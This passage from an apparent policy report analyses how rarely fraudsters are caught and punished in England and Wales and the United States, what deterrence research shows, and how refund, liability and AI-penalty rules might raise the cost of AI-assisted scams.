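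The table has no row for suspects the police cannot reach, because the Bureau had already screened most of them out. It referred only cases with a viable lead, and a fraudster in another country rarely leaves one. *A 'victimless crime'?* (Skidmore, 2025), a report for the Police Foundation think tank, cites a government estimate that about 70% of frauds start overseas or have some other international element. If nearly everyone the police charge works from inside the country, the chance of a charge is about 44 in 10,000 for a purely domestic fraud and close to zero for the rest.

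Punishment is also slow. A fraud case takes more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average case, according to the Home Office. A penalty that far off would seem 15% lighter to an offender who discounts the future at 10% a year, and 44% lighter at 40%, one of the rates that Polinsky and Shavell use.

### The risk to one campaign

A fraudster with many victims runs a greater risk than the chance per fraud suggests. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025, the Home Office reports. If all 4.2 million frauds against individuals came from campaigns with one offender and 50 victims each, there would be 84,000 campaigns, and 4.3% of them would end in a sentence.

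That is probably too high, partly because it leaves out frauds against businesses, which some of the 3,631 people had committed. The Home Office also cites a survey estimate of about 6 million frauds a year against British businesses, and adding these lowers the result to 1.8%. If courts sentence three people for each campaign they punish, it falls to 0.6%. The invented 1% is therefore a reasonable average for England and Wales.

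The average hides a large difference between organisers at home and abroad. If courts reach only the 30% of campaigns that are purely domestic, an organiser inside the country faces a risk of roughly 2% to 14%, and one abroad faces almost none. Even the upper figure may be too high, because many convicted fraudsters never ran a campaign. An employee who cheats an employer is much easier to identify than a stranger on the telephone. In an earlier study of cases that the Bureau had sent to forces in 2016–17, Skidmore and colleagues found that the victim and offender lived in different police areas in 78% of cases, but in the same area in 56% of frauds by company employees.

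### Federal prosecutions in the United States

No American source follows frauds from report to conviction in the same way, but prosecutions are few. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains Justice Department records, counted 428 new defendants for the month in its *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026*. The total includes health-care, tax and securities fraud. Prosecutors classed only 4.2% of the cases, about 18 defendants, as consumer fraud, and another 22.7% as "other" fraud.

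The yearly total was heading for a little over 4,000, half the level of 20 years earlier, according to The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026). Wiggins and Palma's *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was the lowest since at least 1986. One recent cause is that the Trump administration moved federal agents from financial crime to immigration enforcement, which Bantz's *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (2026) links to a 63% drop in tax-fraud investigations.

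If June's proportions held all year, federal prosecutors would charge about 170 people with consumer fraud, or about 1,080 if every "other" fraud were a scam. Gallup estimates that scammers took money from 15.1 million American adults in 2025, so there would be one defendant for every 14,000 to 90,000 victims. If each campaign had 50 victims and each charged campaign produced one defendant, the chance that a campaign leads to a federal charge would be between 0.06% and 0.36%. State prosecutors bring cases too, so the full risk is higher, but federal prosecutors are better placed to pursue scammers who work across state or national borders.

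The best-known estimate for cybercrime is of the same order. *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 study by the think tank Third Way, estimated that fewer than 1% of malicious cyber incidents lead to any enforcement action. A later Third Way report counted three arrests per thousand reported incidents, according to SC Magazine's *Democratic think tank cybercrime enforcement lacks attention money and resources*. By comparison, police closed nearly one in five reported property crimes, Third Way said when it launched a campaign on the subject. The cybercrime estimates are old and concern hacking more than scams. They also leave out unreported incidents, so the true rates were lower.

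### How much police time goes to fraud

British police forces and regional asset-recovery teams had 866 economic crime officers in March 2021. Skidmore puts this at 0.64% of the police workforce, when economic crime made up 42% of all crime. Newer figures are somewhat higher, partly because they count more kinds of job. Knowles (2026), in *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England*, reports that a law firm found 1,970 full-time staff in economic crime and 1,288.5 in cybercrime. Together they make up 1.4% of the 235,773 police workers in the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026) for March 2025.

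According to the law firm's figures, there were 448 fraud and computer-misuse offences for each of these specialists last year, up from 311 in 2020. A specialist who works 1,800 hours a year could spend four hours on each offence. Over those five years, offences rose by 88% and staff by 31%.

More staff might not be enough. The study *Beyond resources* interviewed 24 experienced British officers, who often saw fraud as less harmful than violent crime, less legitimate as police work, and unappealing to investigate. Skidmore reports that general detectives handled all or most fraud investigations in 22 of the 32 forces that answered another survey, although 86% of officers thought specialists should do it. Fraud cases therefore compete with assaults and burglaries for the same detectives.

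### Arrests across borders

Joint operations are the main way police reach offenders abroad. In Operation Serengeti 2.0, which INTERPOL coordinated, investigators from Britain and 18 African countries arrested more than 1,200 people and recovered $97.4 million, according to the Home Office. The suspects had targeted nearly 88,000 victims, or about 73 per arrest. Since 2024 INTERPOL has supported more than 1,500 cross-border fraud cases, involving $1.1 billion. Its fraud-related notices and diffusions, the alerts police forces use to ask one another for help, have increased by 54%.

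These numbers are small compared with the scale of fraud. Serengeti 2.0 recovered about 0.02% of the $442 billion that INTERPOL estimates is lost worldwide, and the $1.1 billion is about 0.25%. Even if true losses were a tenth of that estimate, the recovered money would be only 0.2%. The 1,200 arrests are also few compared with the at least 300,000 people who work in scams, many of them captives.

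Britain runs its own yearly police operation against fraud, Operation Henhouse. In February 2026 it led to 557 arrests and the seizure of more than £18.1 million in cash and assets, according to the City of London Police's *Operation Henhouse delivers strongest results yet in landmark fifth year* (2026). Police Professional's *Response to fraud must transform faster, warns City of London Police* (2026) reports that police also froze £9 million in accounts. At the rate in the ONS survey, fraudsters commit about 350,000 frauds against individuals in a month, or roughly 630 for every arrest in the operation, and an arrest may not lead to a charge.

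### How AI could change each link

Enforcement was weakening well before criminals had generative AI. The Home Office reports that fraud prosecutions in England and Wales have fallen by 56% since 2015. Credit Strategy's *Scotland sees sharp rise in fraud cases despite drop in solvability* reports that the share of Scottish frauds for which police gathered enough evidence to start proceedings fell from 50.6% to 16.5% in the ten years to 2023–24. ChatGPT appeared only near the end of that period. No source here measures how AI has changed any link in the chain, so most of what follows is reasoning from documented uses of AI.

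AI probably makes it harder to link one fraud report to another. Two victims of the same call centre might once have described the same script, but a language model can word every message differently. Signs of AI writing are also a poor clue, because the security company KnowBe4 found AI-generated elements in about 86% of phishing emails, according to TechTarget.

Payments are harder to vary than messages. Suppose the 50 victims in the base campaign pay into ten mule accounts, five to each, and six of them report the fraud. The chance that at least two reports name the same account is 79%, however different the messages were. With 25 accounts the chance falls to 29%, and with a separate account for every victim it is zero. Forged identities could therefore hide a campaign better than varied text, if they let fraudsters open accounts cheaply. INTERPOL has seen more AI-assisted synthetic identities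 in its members' reports, but it does not say how many investigations have failed because of them.

False identities also make fraudsters harder to trace, because an account in an invented person's name doesn't lead police to a real person. But fraudsters could already hide without AI. The Home Office says overseas groups use internet calling to display British phone numbers and private networks to conceal where they are. Police did not know the offender's location in 49% of the Scottish cyber frauds they analysed.

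Insiders such as Koorimannil, who smuggled out work records, expose these businesses, and smaller teams would leave police with fewer such witnesses. This loss is a forecast, because the compounds still employ large staffs.

Most of the documented gains for investigators come from records that scammers leave when they use AI or cryptocurrency. OpenAI could describe the Cambodian network's staff announcements and records of workers' debts because the staff had typed them into ChatGPT. In a call centre without AI, police might have had to seize a notebook or a phone to learn as much. Scammers who paid AI vendors in cryptocurrency left transactions that let Chainalysis identify their wallets. AI-assisted analysis also helped American agents make the $225 million seizure mentioned above.

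A provider's logs help catch a fraudster only if they help identify a person. OpenAI usually responds by banning accounts, and an organiser in a country that does not cooperate can open new ones. Criminals who run an open model on their own computers create no provider logs, so this kind of detection may push the more careful ones towards open models.

AI might also affect how many offenders the victims' police can reach. If translation software lets people target richer countries from places where few speak the victims' languages, more offenders will be beyond the reach of those police. If AI also draws in beginners who live in the richer countries, the police there will have more suspects they can arrest. The forum evidence suggests that there are still few such beginners.

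The British government's plans target the weakest parts of fraud enforcement. It has committed £31 million to an Online Crime Centre, due to start work in April 2026, where police, banks, telecoms firms and technology companies will combine data on phone numbers, websites and accounts. The Home Office also wants AI tools to help investigators recover stolen money and sort digital evidence, a task that contributes to the long wait before a charge. By early 2028 it plans to have a system that traces a fraudulent call or text back to the network where it began. It has not yet published results from these projects. The tracing system could show which network let a foreign caller in, but police would still need another country's help to arrest the caller.

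## Whether fraudsters respond to the threat of punishment

The British plans assume that fraudsters will commit less fraud if they are more likely to be arrested, but there is very little direct evidence on scammers. Most research on deterrence concerns street crime, though a few studies cover white-collar offenders and computer crime. The computer-crime studies are the most useful because they cover offences that software made cheap to commit and that cross borders easily.

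### Police, prison and street crime

In *Deterrence*, Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviews several decades of research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin cautions that nearly all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of arrest, not the later steps towards punishment, so it does not show that sending more of the people already caught to prison would deter anyone else.

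*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed the economics literature and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good legal jobs, but far less that it responds to heavier sentences. Another study by Chalfin and McCrary, covering American cities from 1960 to 2010, estimated that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5% (an elasticity of about −0.5), with each crime weighted by its cost to society, so a murder counts for much more than a theft. Police reduced violent crime more than property crime.

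Nagin relies on five studies of prison, which mostly found that harsher punishment has little effect:

| Change in the threat | What happened |
|---|---|
| California's "third strike", with 25 years or more in prison | About 20% fewer arrests than among similar offenders with one strike |
| Longer federal terms for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | A tiny fall in offending, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
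| Adult courts for young men across the United States | They put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but did not clearly offend less |
| Imminent short jail terms for unpaid fines | Many more people paid |

Nagin infers that the first months of a sentence deter much more than adding years to a long one. Third-strike prison terms probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have.

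A study of an Italian mass pardon found a much larger response to severity. Released prisoners who reoffended had to serve the rest of their old sentence as well as the new one, and each 10% increase in the sentence they faced was associated with 7.4% fewer convictions. But Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that reviewed this research, points out that the prisoners with less of their old sentence left had also spent longer in overcrowded prisons, which may have made them more likely to reoffend.

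These results are hard to apply to fraud. The studies of police numbers mostly use the FBI's index of serious crimes, which includes crimes such as murder, robbery and burglary but leaves out fraud. Nagin also thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops a crime before it happens. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime cut calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin found much less evidence that police deter crime by investigating it afterwards, which is most of what they do about fraud.

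When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Fraudsters may never have worried much about patrols, or the police may have been catching few of them. Either way, the episode gives little reason to expect that more officers on the street would reduce scams.

### White-collar offenders after prison

Many criminologists expected white-collar offenders to respond strongly to punishment, because they plan their crimes and have jobs and reputations to lose. Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, in *Specific Deterrence in a Sample of Offenders Convicted of White Collar Crimes*, tested this on 742 people convicted in seven American federal courts. They compared offenders who went to prison with others who were about as likely to be imprisoned but were not, and followed both groups for about ten years. Prison made no detectable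 difference to reoffending.

The study was not a randomised experiment, and rearrests miss most new frauds because police catch so few fraudsters. It also compares prison with a conviction that did not lead to prison. If the conviction had already ended these people's careers, they may have had little left to lose by going to prison, which would fit Nagin's view that much of the threat comes from arrest. The finding covers only the effect on the people punished (specific deterrence), not the effect on colleagues who stayed honest because they saw someone go to prison.

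A 2014 systematic review of research on corporate crime, led by the criminologist Sally Simpson for the Campbell Collaboration, found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions alone. Combining several measures, such as inspections, penalties and cooperation with firms, worked better. Regulators can inspect a company repeatedly because they know its address, but they rarely know where a scammer is.

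### Warnings on hacked computers

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on real intruders. The researchers set up computers solely for hackers to break into, 86 in the first experiment and 502 in the second, and showed some intruders a warning banner. The second experiment recorded 3,768 intrusions.

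The banner significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or come back less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders limit what they do without giving it up. The banner shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast connection, which are more useful to an intruder. A follow-up by Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), *The effect of a surveillance banner in an attacked computer system*, tested a notice about surveillance. It made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits, which the researchers describe as "modest support" for restrictive deterrence.

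If scammers behave the same way, a credible warning might make them drop a victim sooner, particularly one who has little money. Victims with the largest savings would benefit least. Being wary can also protect fraudsters, since police have less reason to investigate someone who takes less from each person.

### Police against attack-for-hire websites

The best measurements of how police action affects a computer crime concern "booters", websites that let customers pay to knock someone offline by flooding their connection with traffic. A month's subscription costs $10 to $20 and requires no skill, and many people fear AI will make fraud similarly cheap and easy. Unlike scams, the attacks leave traces that researchers can count every week.

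Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, recorded attacks with decoy machines that attackers unknowingly used. Their model, fitted to data from June 2016 to April 2019, has roughly this form:

**ln(expected attacks in a week) = trend + season + b × D**

D is 1 in the weeks after a police action and 0 otherwise, and b measures the action's effect. For the FBI's December 2018 operation, b was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, there were about a third fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season.

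Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used the same method on a larger campaign that began in December 2022. Together, the two studies give these results:

| Action | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closed its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| British police adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stopped in the UK | About 7 to 8 months |
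| Takedown of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai network and other events, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 web addresses, with three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| Seizure of 49 web addresses, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Seizure of 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

A 32% fall in attacks lasting ten weeks prevents about 6% of a year's attacks, and a 30% fall lasting six weeks prevents about 3.5%. If police could repeat the operation every six weeks, they might hold attacks down all year, but the weak result in May 2023 suggests that repeated operations become less effective.

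The figures probably overstate the effect of police action. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events in the news, so they could have credited a court case with a drop that had another cause. Only two of the six sentencings on their timeline during the modelled period preceded a significant fall, which is why they conclude that publicised court cases have no consistent effect. Attacks also fell in two of the four datasets around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so part of the fall in December 2022 may be seasonal.

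More than half of the sites seized in December 2022 came back, typically within a day, and all those seized in May 2023 returned within a median of two days. After the 2018 operation, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) traced one seized service to a new address that its owner had registered six months earlier and left unused. But the replacement sites in 2022 attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the originals, and some operators left the market.

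When someone in the UK searched for a booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks, Google showed an advert from the National Crime Agency explaining that the attacks were illegal. In 2017, attacks on British targets had been growing more slowly than attacks on American ones. During the campaign, attacks on American targets grew faster, while the number on British targets stayed flat. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and growth resumed within months of its end. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results.

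Collier and colleagues doubt that this was deterrence in Becker's sense, because many booter users thought the service was more or less legal and the adverts corrected that mistake. Few people who pose as a stranger's grandchild think it is legal, so adverts about penalties would probably do less to stop them. They might work better on money mules, some of whom think they have found a job or are doing a friend a favour.

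Takedowns may also change who stays in a market. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that turning booters from casual tools into a niche for committed criminals would itself be a success. Fraud police would find that result harder to accept, since committed fraudsters take most of the money.

### Caning in Singapore and executions in China

Singapore and China punish scammers much more severely. In November 2025 Singapore's parliament made caning mandatory for scammers, with six to 24 strokes. The law took effect at the end of December. Courts may also order up to 12 strokes for people who help scammers, such as by supplying bank accounts. Singapore does not cane women, or men over 50.

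A further fall in Singapore's scam losses in 2026 would be weak evidence that caning deters scammers, because losses were already falling before parliament voted for it and other measures could also explain the decline. Police recorded about S$456 million of scam losses in the first half of 2025, roughly 13% less than a year earlier, and about a quarter fewer cases. They had also gained the power to restrict the accounts of victims who would not stop paying, and new rules made banks and telecoms firms share some losses.

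A better test would look at mule accounts, because Singapore can cane only the people it can catch. Most callers work abroad, while the mules who supply local accounts live in Singapore. If the law deters mules, their accounts should become scarcer and more expensive compared with those in a similar country that did not change its penalties. The number of calls from abroad might hardly change.

In January 2026, China executed 11 members of the Ming family, which had run scam compounds in northern Myanmar. A few days later, it executed four members of a second family, the Bais. The courts had convicted them of killings and unlawful detention as well as fraud and illegal gambling, so the cases don't show how China punishes someone who only runs scams.

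The executions also followed a long campaign. From 2023 Chinese police worked with the authorities in Myanmar, who handed over tens of thousands of suspects, and armed groups captured the Ming family's home town of Laukkai in January 2024. Arrests and war had therefore closed the family's business two years before the executions. Any fall in fraud against Chinese victims could be due to the arrests, the lost territory, the removal of offenders or the fear of execution, since each would reduce fraud.

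There is little sign that the compounds' owners gave up. AP's satellite evidence of at least 25 new sites deep inside Myanmar covers the months since autumn 2025, but some builders may have started before the executions, so this is weak evidence too. Owners who feared punishment could also switch from targeting Chinese citizens to targeting people whose governments are less able to reach the owners, which would be easier than closing. Deterrence that protects one country may therefore move the losses to another.

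### What American courts impose for fraud

Federal sentences for fraud depend mainly on the amount of money involved. The US Sentencing Commission's guidelines give each offence a number of levels, and a table converts the total into a range of months. Wire fraud starts at 7 levels. A loss table adds more levels, from 2 for losses above $6,500 to 30 for losses above $550 million. Having ten or more victims adds at least 2, and courts can add more for leading the scheme, using sophisticated means or targeting vulnerable people. A guilty plea usually takes off 2 or 3 levels.

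For someone with no criminal record and more than ten victims, the 2025 guidelines give these ranges before any other adjustment:

| Loss above | Levels for the loss | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 4 | 13 | 12 to 18 months |
| $250,000 | 12 | 21 | 37 to 46 months |
| $3.5 million | 18 | 27 | 70 to 87 months |
| $25 million | 22 | 31 | 108 to 135 months |

Judges don't have to follow the guidelines and often impose shorter sentences. In recent years the average sentence under the guideline for theft and fraud has been around two years.

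The base campaign, with 50 victims and $25,000 of losses, falls in the first row. If the offender values each year of freedom at $50,000, a term of 12 to 18 months costs them $50,000 to $75,000, compared with $200,000 in the base example. With a 1% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $500 to $750 instead of $2,000.

The table also shows that the expected punishment rises little as the fraud grows. Increasing a fraud from just over $15,000 to just over $250,000 adds 25 months at the bottom of the sentencing range, which is worth about $104,000. At a 1% chance of punishment, that is an expected cost of about $1,000 for $235,000 more in takings. By Stigler's standard, a fraudster who has already started has almost no reason to stop. This is almost entirely because the chance of punishment is so low. At 50%, the same 25 months would cost the offender $52,000 on average.

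Only Congress can raise maximum sentences, but the president can tell officials which crimes to pursue. An executive order of 6 March 2026 treats cybercrime as an attack on Americans by transnational criminal organisations. According to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, it required several departments and the attorney general to prepare an action plan by July. The order could deter fraud if it raised the chance of arrest, but agents had been moving from financial crime to immigration enforcement. According to the article, the United States also still had no national fraud strategy, central reporting system or centre for combining data.

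### The case for a heavier penalty when offenders use AI

Congress has considered several ways to punish AI-assisted fraud more heavily. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, described above, had not advanced past introduction by mid-June 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's legislative tracker (2026). In April, its sponsor, Ted Lieu, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 proposals that also covers AI-enabled crimes. The House referred it to seven committees (GovInfo, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026).

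In June Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would raise penalties for AI-enabled fraud and temporarily block state laws regulating AI models (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). The block is much more contentious than the penalties and could delay them. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

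The loss table already accounts for the reach of AI-enabled scams. If AI lets someone steal ten times as much, the larger loss raises the sentence, and courts also count money the offender tried but failed to steal. Supporters of an extra penalty for using AI argue, as Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* puts it, that older fraud laws no longer match the speed and reach of these scams. Such a penalty would apply equally to a man who used AI to translate one email and a gang that used it to clone a child's voice, unless judges distinguished between them.

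There are two better arguments for heavier penalties when fraud uses AI. AI may make offenders harder to catch, and in Becker's model a lower probability of punishment justifies a heavier one. A fake call from a supposedly kidnapped child also causes terror that the loss table does not measure. The second argument supports a penalty for the impersonation itself, whether the caller uses a voice clone or an actor. A separate bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, comes closer to such a penalty because it targets digital impersonation, according to a later edition of Steptoe's tracker.

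An AI penalty could discourage AI use only if the added risk outweighed what AI is worth to the fraudster. In the base campaign, cheaper contacts are worth $4,500. The extra punishment needed to cancel that gain is:

**extra punishment = $4,500 / p**

At a 1% chance of punishment, the extra punishment needed is $450,000, or nine more years in prison. For an organiser inside England and Wales, whose risk might be as high as 14%, it is only about eight more months. A two-level increase in the American sentencing guidelines would add six months to the bottom of the range in the first row of the sentencing table. So a modest extra penalty for using AI could matter to offenders whom the police already catch fairly often, but hardly at all to anyone else.

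Raising a statutory maximum does even less when the usual sentence is far below it. The bill would raise the usual maximum fine for wire fraud from $250,000 to $1 million. At a 1% chance of punishment, that adds $7,500 to the expected penalty, more than AI is worth to the campaign, but only if judges impose the maximum and a person who made about $10,000 in profit can pay it.

Offenders would also have to know about the rule. The scam workers who asked ChatGPT about penalties had already started the job, and the young Americans in the age-of-majority study noticed that the risk had risen but did not change their behaviour. Adverts like the British ones, which reached people as they were looking for the service, may be a cheap way to inform offenders. An AI company could similarly show a legal warning when it refuses a suspicious request, though nobody knows whether that would deter scammers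 or just lead them to use another model.

Finally, prosecutors would have to prove that the offender used AI. PolicyRisk notes that the AI Fraud Deterrence Act would take its definition of AI from a 2020 law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which is broad enough to include ordinary translation software and perhaps a program that sorts a contact list. Defence lawyers could argue over what counts as AI, and prosecutors could threaten a longer sentence to obtain a guilty plea.

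The wording of a message rarely proves that a fraudster used AI, so the evidence would have to come from a seized phone, a payment to an AI vendor or a provider's logs. The police would usually need to find the suspect before they could get that evidence. The extra penalty for using AI would fall mainly on careless users of commercial chatbots, who are already the easiest to catch.

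## Whether prevention and liability can raise the cost of fraud

For a fraudster with a 1% chance of conviction, it takes $450,000 of extra punishment to cancel the $4,500 that cheaper contacts add to the base campaign. Prevention avoids that arithmetic because, as noted above, it costs the fraudster something in every campaign. Each measure acts on one or two terms of the campaign formula, and a moderate change in any of them would cancel the gain:

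| Measure | Term it changes | Change that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment warnings and holds, checks on the payee's name, filters on calls and texts | r, the conversion rate | From 0.05% to 0.035% |
| Freezing transfers and closing mule accounts | k, the share the fraudster keeps | From 60% to 42% |
| AI guardrails, decoy victims, dearer advertising | c, the cost per contact | From half a cent back to 5 cents |
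| Identity checks on advertisers and account holders | F, the fixed cost | From $2,000 to $6,500 |

The table omits refunds because they take nothing from the fraudster. A refund moves the loss from the victim to a bank, and may help the next scammer by restoring savings that can be stolen again. Refund rules reduce fraud only if they give banks a reason to stop more payments.

### Britain's refund rule

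Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom a scammer tricked into sending money. They must refund up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100. They may also refuse a customer who took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rule leaves out payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

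Many large banks already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, so the bigger change was making the firm that receives the stolen money pay half of the refund. A bank that spent £30 to keep £100 of stolen money out of its mule accounts generally saved nothing before the rule, but would now save £50 in refunds.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found results that fit this incentive. Authorised push payment (APP) scams over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, took 21% less in the rule's first year than in 2023, or £73 million less a year. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut it by at most 23%, and some did not cut it at all.

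Firms with unusually bad figures in one year tend to have better figures the next year whatever they do, so part of that pattern may be chance. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Interviews support the link, since firms said the rule had prompted or hastened many, but not all, of their new controls.

UK Finance reported a rise in losses of this kind in 2025, mostly because of the delay in its figures described above. Frontier Economics instead counts a scam when the victim pays. Investment scams account for the largest losses, but they can take 18 months to surface, so the evaluation cannot yet show whether the rule has reduced them.

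If the 21% fall came entirely from a lower conversion rate, the base campaign at half a cent a contact would make $7,350 instead of $10,500, which would erase 70% of the gain from AI. This is a rough estimate, because a national total can also fall when scammers run fewer campaigns.

Cheap contacts are most useful to scammers who take small sums, and the British rule is weakest against small scams because a bank that uses the £100 deduction pays nothing on a £90 scam. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700 but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams involving goods and services. Some scammers had also begun asking for several small payments instead of one large one. Frontier Economics does not attribute this to AI, and other causes are possible.

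### Careless customers, costs and delays

The oldest objection to refunds is that people will take less care with money they expect to get back. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign of this. Over the 18 months to March 2026, firms returned 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, and turned down 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. (Frontier Economics puts the refunded share at 65%, up from 54% before the rule, because it also counts scams that the rule leaves out.)

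The evidence that the guarantee hasn't made customers careless is weaker than it looks. Firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to apply even when they think a customer was reckless, so a low number of refused claims doesn't show that few customers were reckless. More importantly, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed. People can't become careless because of a guarantee they have never heard of, so its effect on their behavior will be tested if more of them learn about it.

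Customers may also invent scams to claim refunds. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason. A few firms suspected more false claims but could not prove them. A false claim needs only a story and some supporting messages, which AI can write cheaply.

Banks have paid for the improvement mainly through prevention and paperwork. Their total refund bill did not change, because they refunded a larger share of smaller losses. Other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, and subtracting these from the £73 million benefit leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. One firm's refund costs rose by 2.6% of its revenue, and Frontier Economics heard concerns that such costs could keep new firms out or lead existing ones to drop riskier customers.

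Screening for scams also delays some genuine payments, which is hard to avoid because fraud is rare. After the rule took effect, about £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments went to scammers. If a bank's software caught 80% of that and wrongly stopped 0.1% of genuine money, then for each £1 million sent it would stop £93 of fraud and about £1,000 of genuine payments, or about £11 of genuine payments for every £1 of fraud. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would bring the ratio down to about one to one.

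This is why British firms have aimed their extra checks at the payments and accounts where fraud is more common, such as payments to crypto exchanges, payments abroad and suspected mule accounts. Use of Faster Payments has kept growing despite the delays.

### Liability for firms that fall short

Other governments have chosen rules under which a firm pays mainly when it has neglected a duty, as under the negligence rule described earlier.

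Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets the order in which parties are responsible for losses from phishing scams. The bank pays if it failed in a listed duty, such as sending transaction alerts. If the bank did its part but a telecoms firm failed, for instance by not filtering scam texts, the telecoms firm pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss. The framework does not cover payments that the victim knowingly made, so it does not reach the romance and investment scams where AI conversation could help scammers most. Singapore's total scam losses fell in the first half of 2025, but the total includes many scams that the framework does not cover, so the fall is weak evidence that it works.

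Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers telecoms firms and digital platforms as well as banks. The government designated these as the first regulated sectors on 22 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The financial regulator, ASIC, says in *Scams Prevention Framework* that most duties begin on 31 March 2027. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that penalties can reach A$50 million per breach and that victims have a right to sue.

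Draft rules would also refund verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation. That would spare victims and banks disputes over small sums, but it would risk carelessness and false claims for losses of the size that cheap mass scams produce. The Australian Banking Association, the banks' trade body, responded in its *ABA statement on Scam Prevention Framework* (2026) that the settings should make the country a less attractive target for scammers and keep customers careful. Its members have an interest in paying less, but Australian losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, before any of these duties applied, so a country can reduce fraud losses without making banks refund them.

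The European Union is close to adopting a mix of the two approaches. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member governments, approved the new payment rules by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December, and Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

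Under the new rules, a bank must refund a customer in full if a scammer posed as that bank through channels that seemed to belong to it. The customer must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or to justify a refusal on grounds of the customer's fraud or gross negligence, which it must prove. By default, a payment limit raised by phone or app will take effect after four hours, so a caller cannot talk a customer into raising the limit and emptying the account immediately.

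The refund does not cover victims of scammers who pose as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. A European victim of the grandparent scam would normally get nothing, even though a cloned voice probably helps a scammer pose as a grandchild more than as a bank clerk. The rule also gives scammers a reason to stop posing as banks, because banks will work hardest to prevent the scams whose victims they must refund.

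European banks already face strict duties over payments that a thief makes without the customer's consent. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish woman who had typed her login details into a fake bank site and lost about €700. Her bank had to refund her at once even if she had been grossly negligent, and could then try to recover the money from her. A bank may often decide that proving negligence would cost more than the €700 it could recover.

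### Platforms that sell the advertising

Frontier Economics reports that about 69% of British scams begin on online platforms and 12% begin with a phone call or text. Scams that begin online account for 30% of the money lost and those that begin by phone for 31%, so the average phone scam takes roughly six times as much as the average online one. Britain's refund rule puts the whole cost on payment firms and none on online platforms or phone companies.

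Platforms may earn money from scams. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal documents had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta replied that the estimate was rough, too broad and included many legitimate ads. Because the estimate combines scams with banned goods, it also doesn't show how much scammers alone paid.

Scammers who buy ads pay for each person they reach. If that costs 5 cents, free AI-generated text and images save them very little. A platform that charged suspicious advertisers more would raise the cost per contact, but it would also profit from their business.

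The European Commission accused Meta on 3 December 2026 of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026). The finding is preliminary, and Meta can contest it. The new payment rules would add a financial incentive by letting a bank that has refunded a victim recover the money from a platform that knew of the fraudulent content and left it up (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*).

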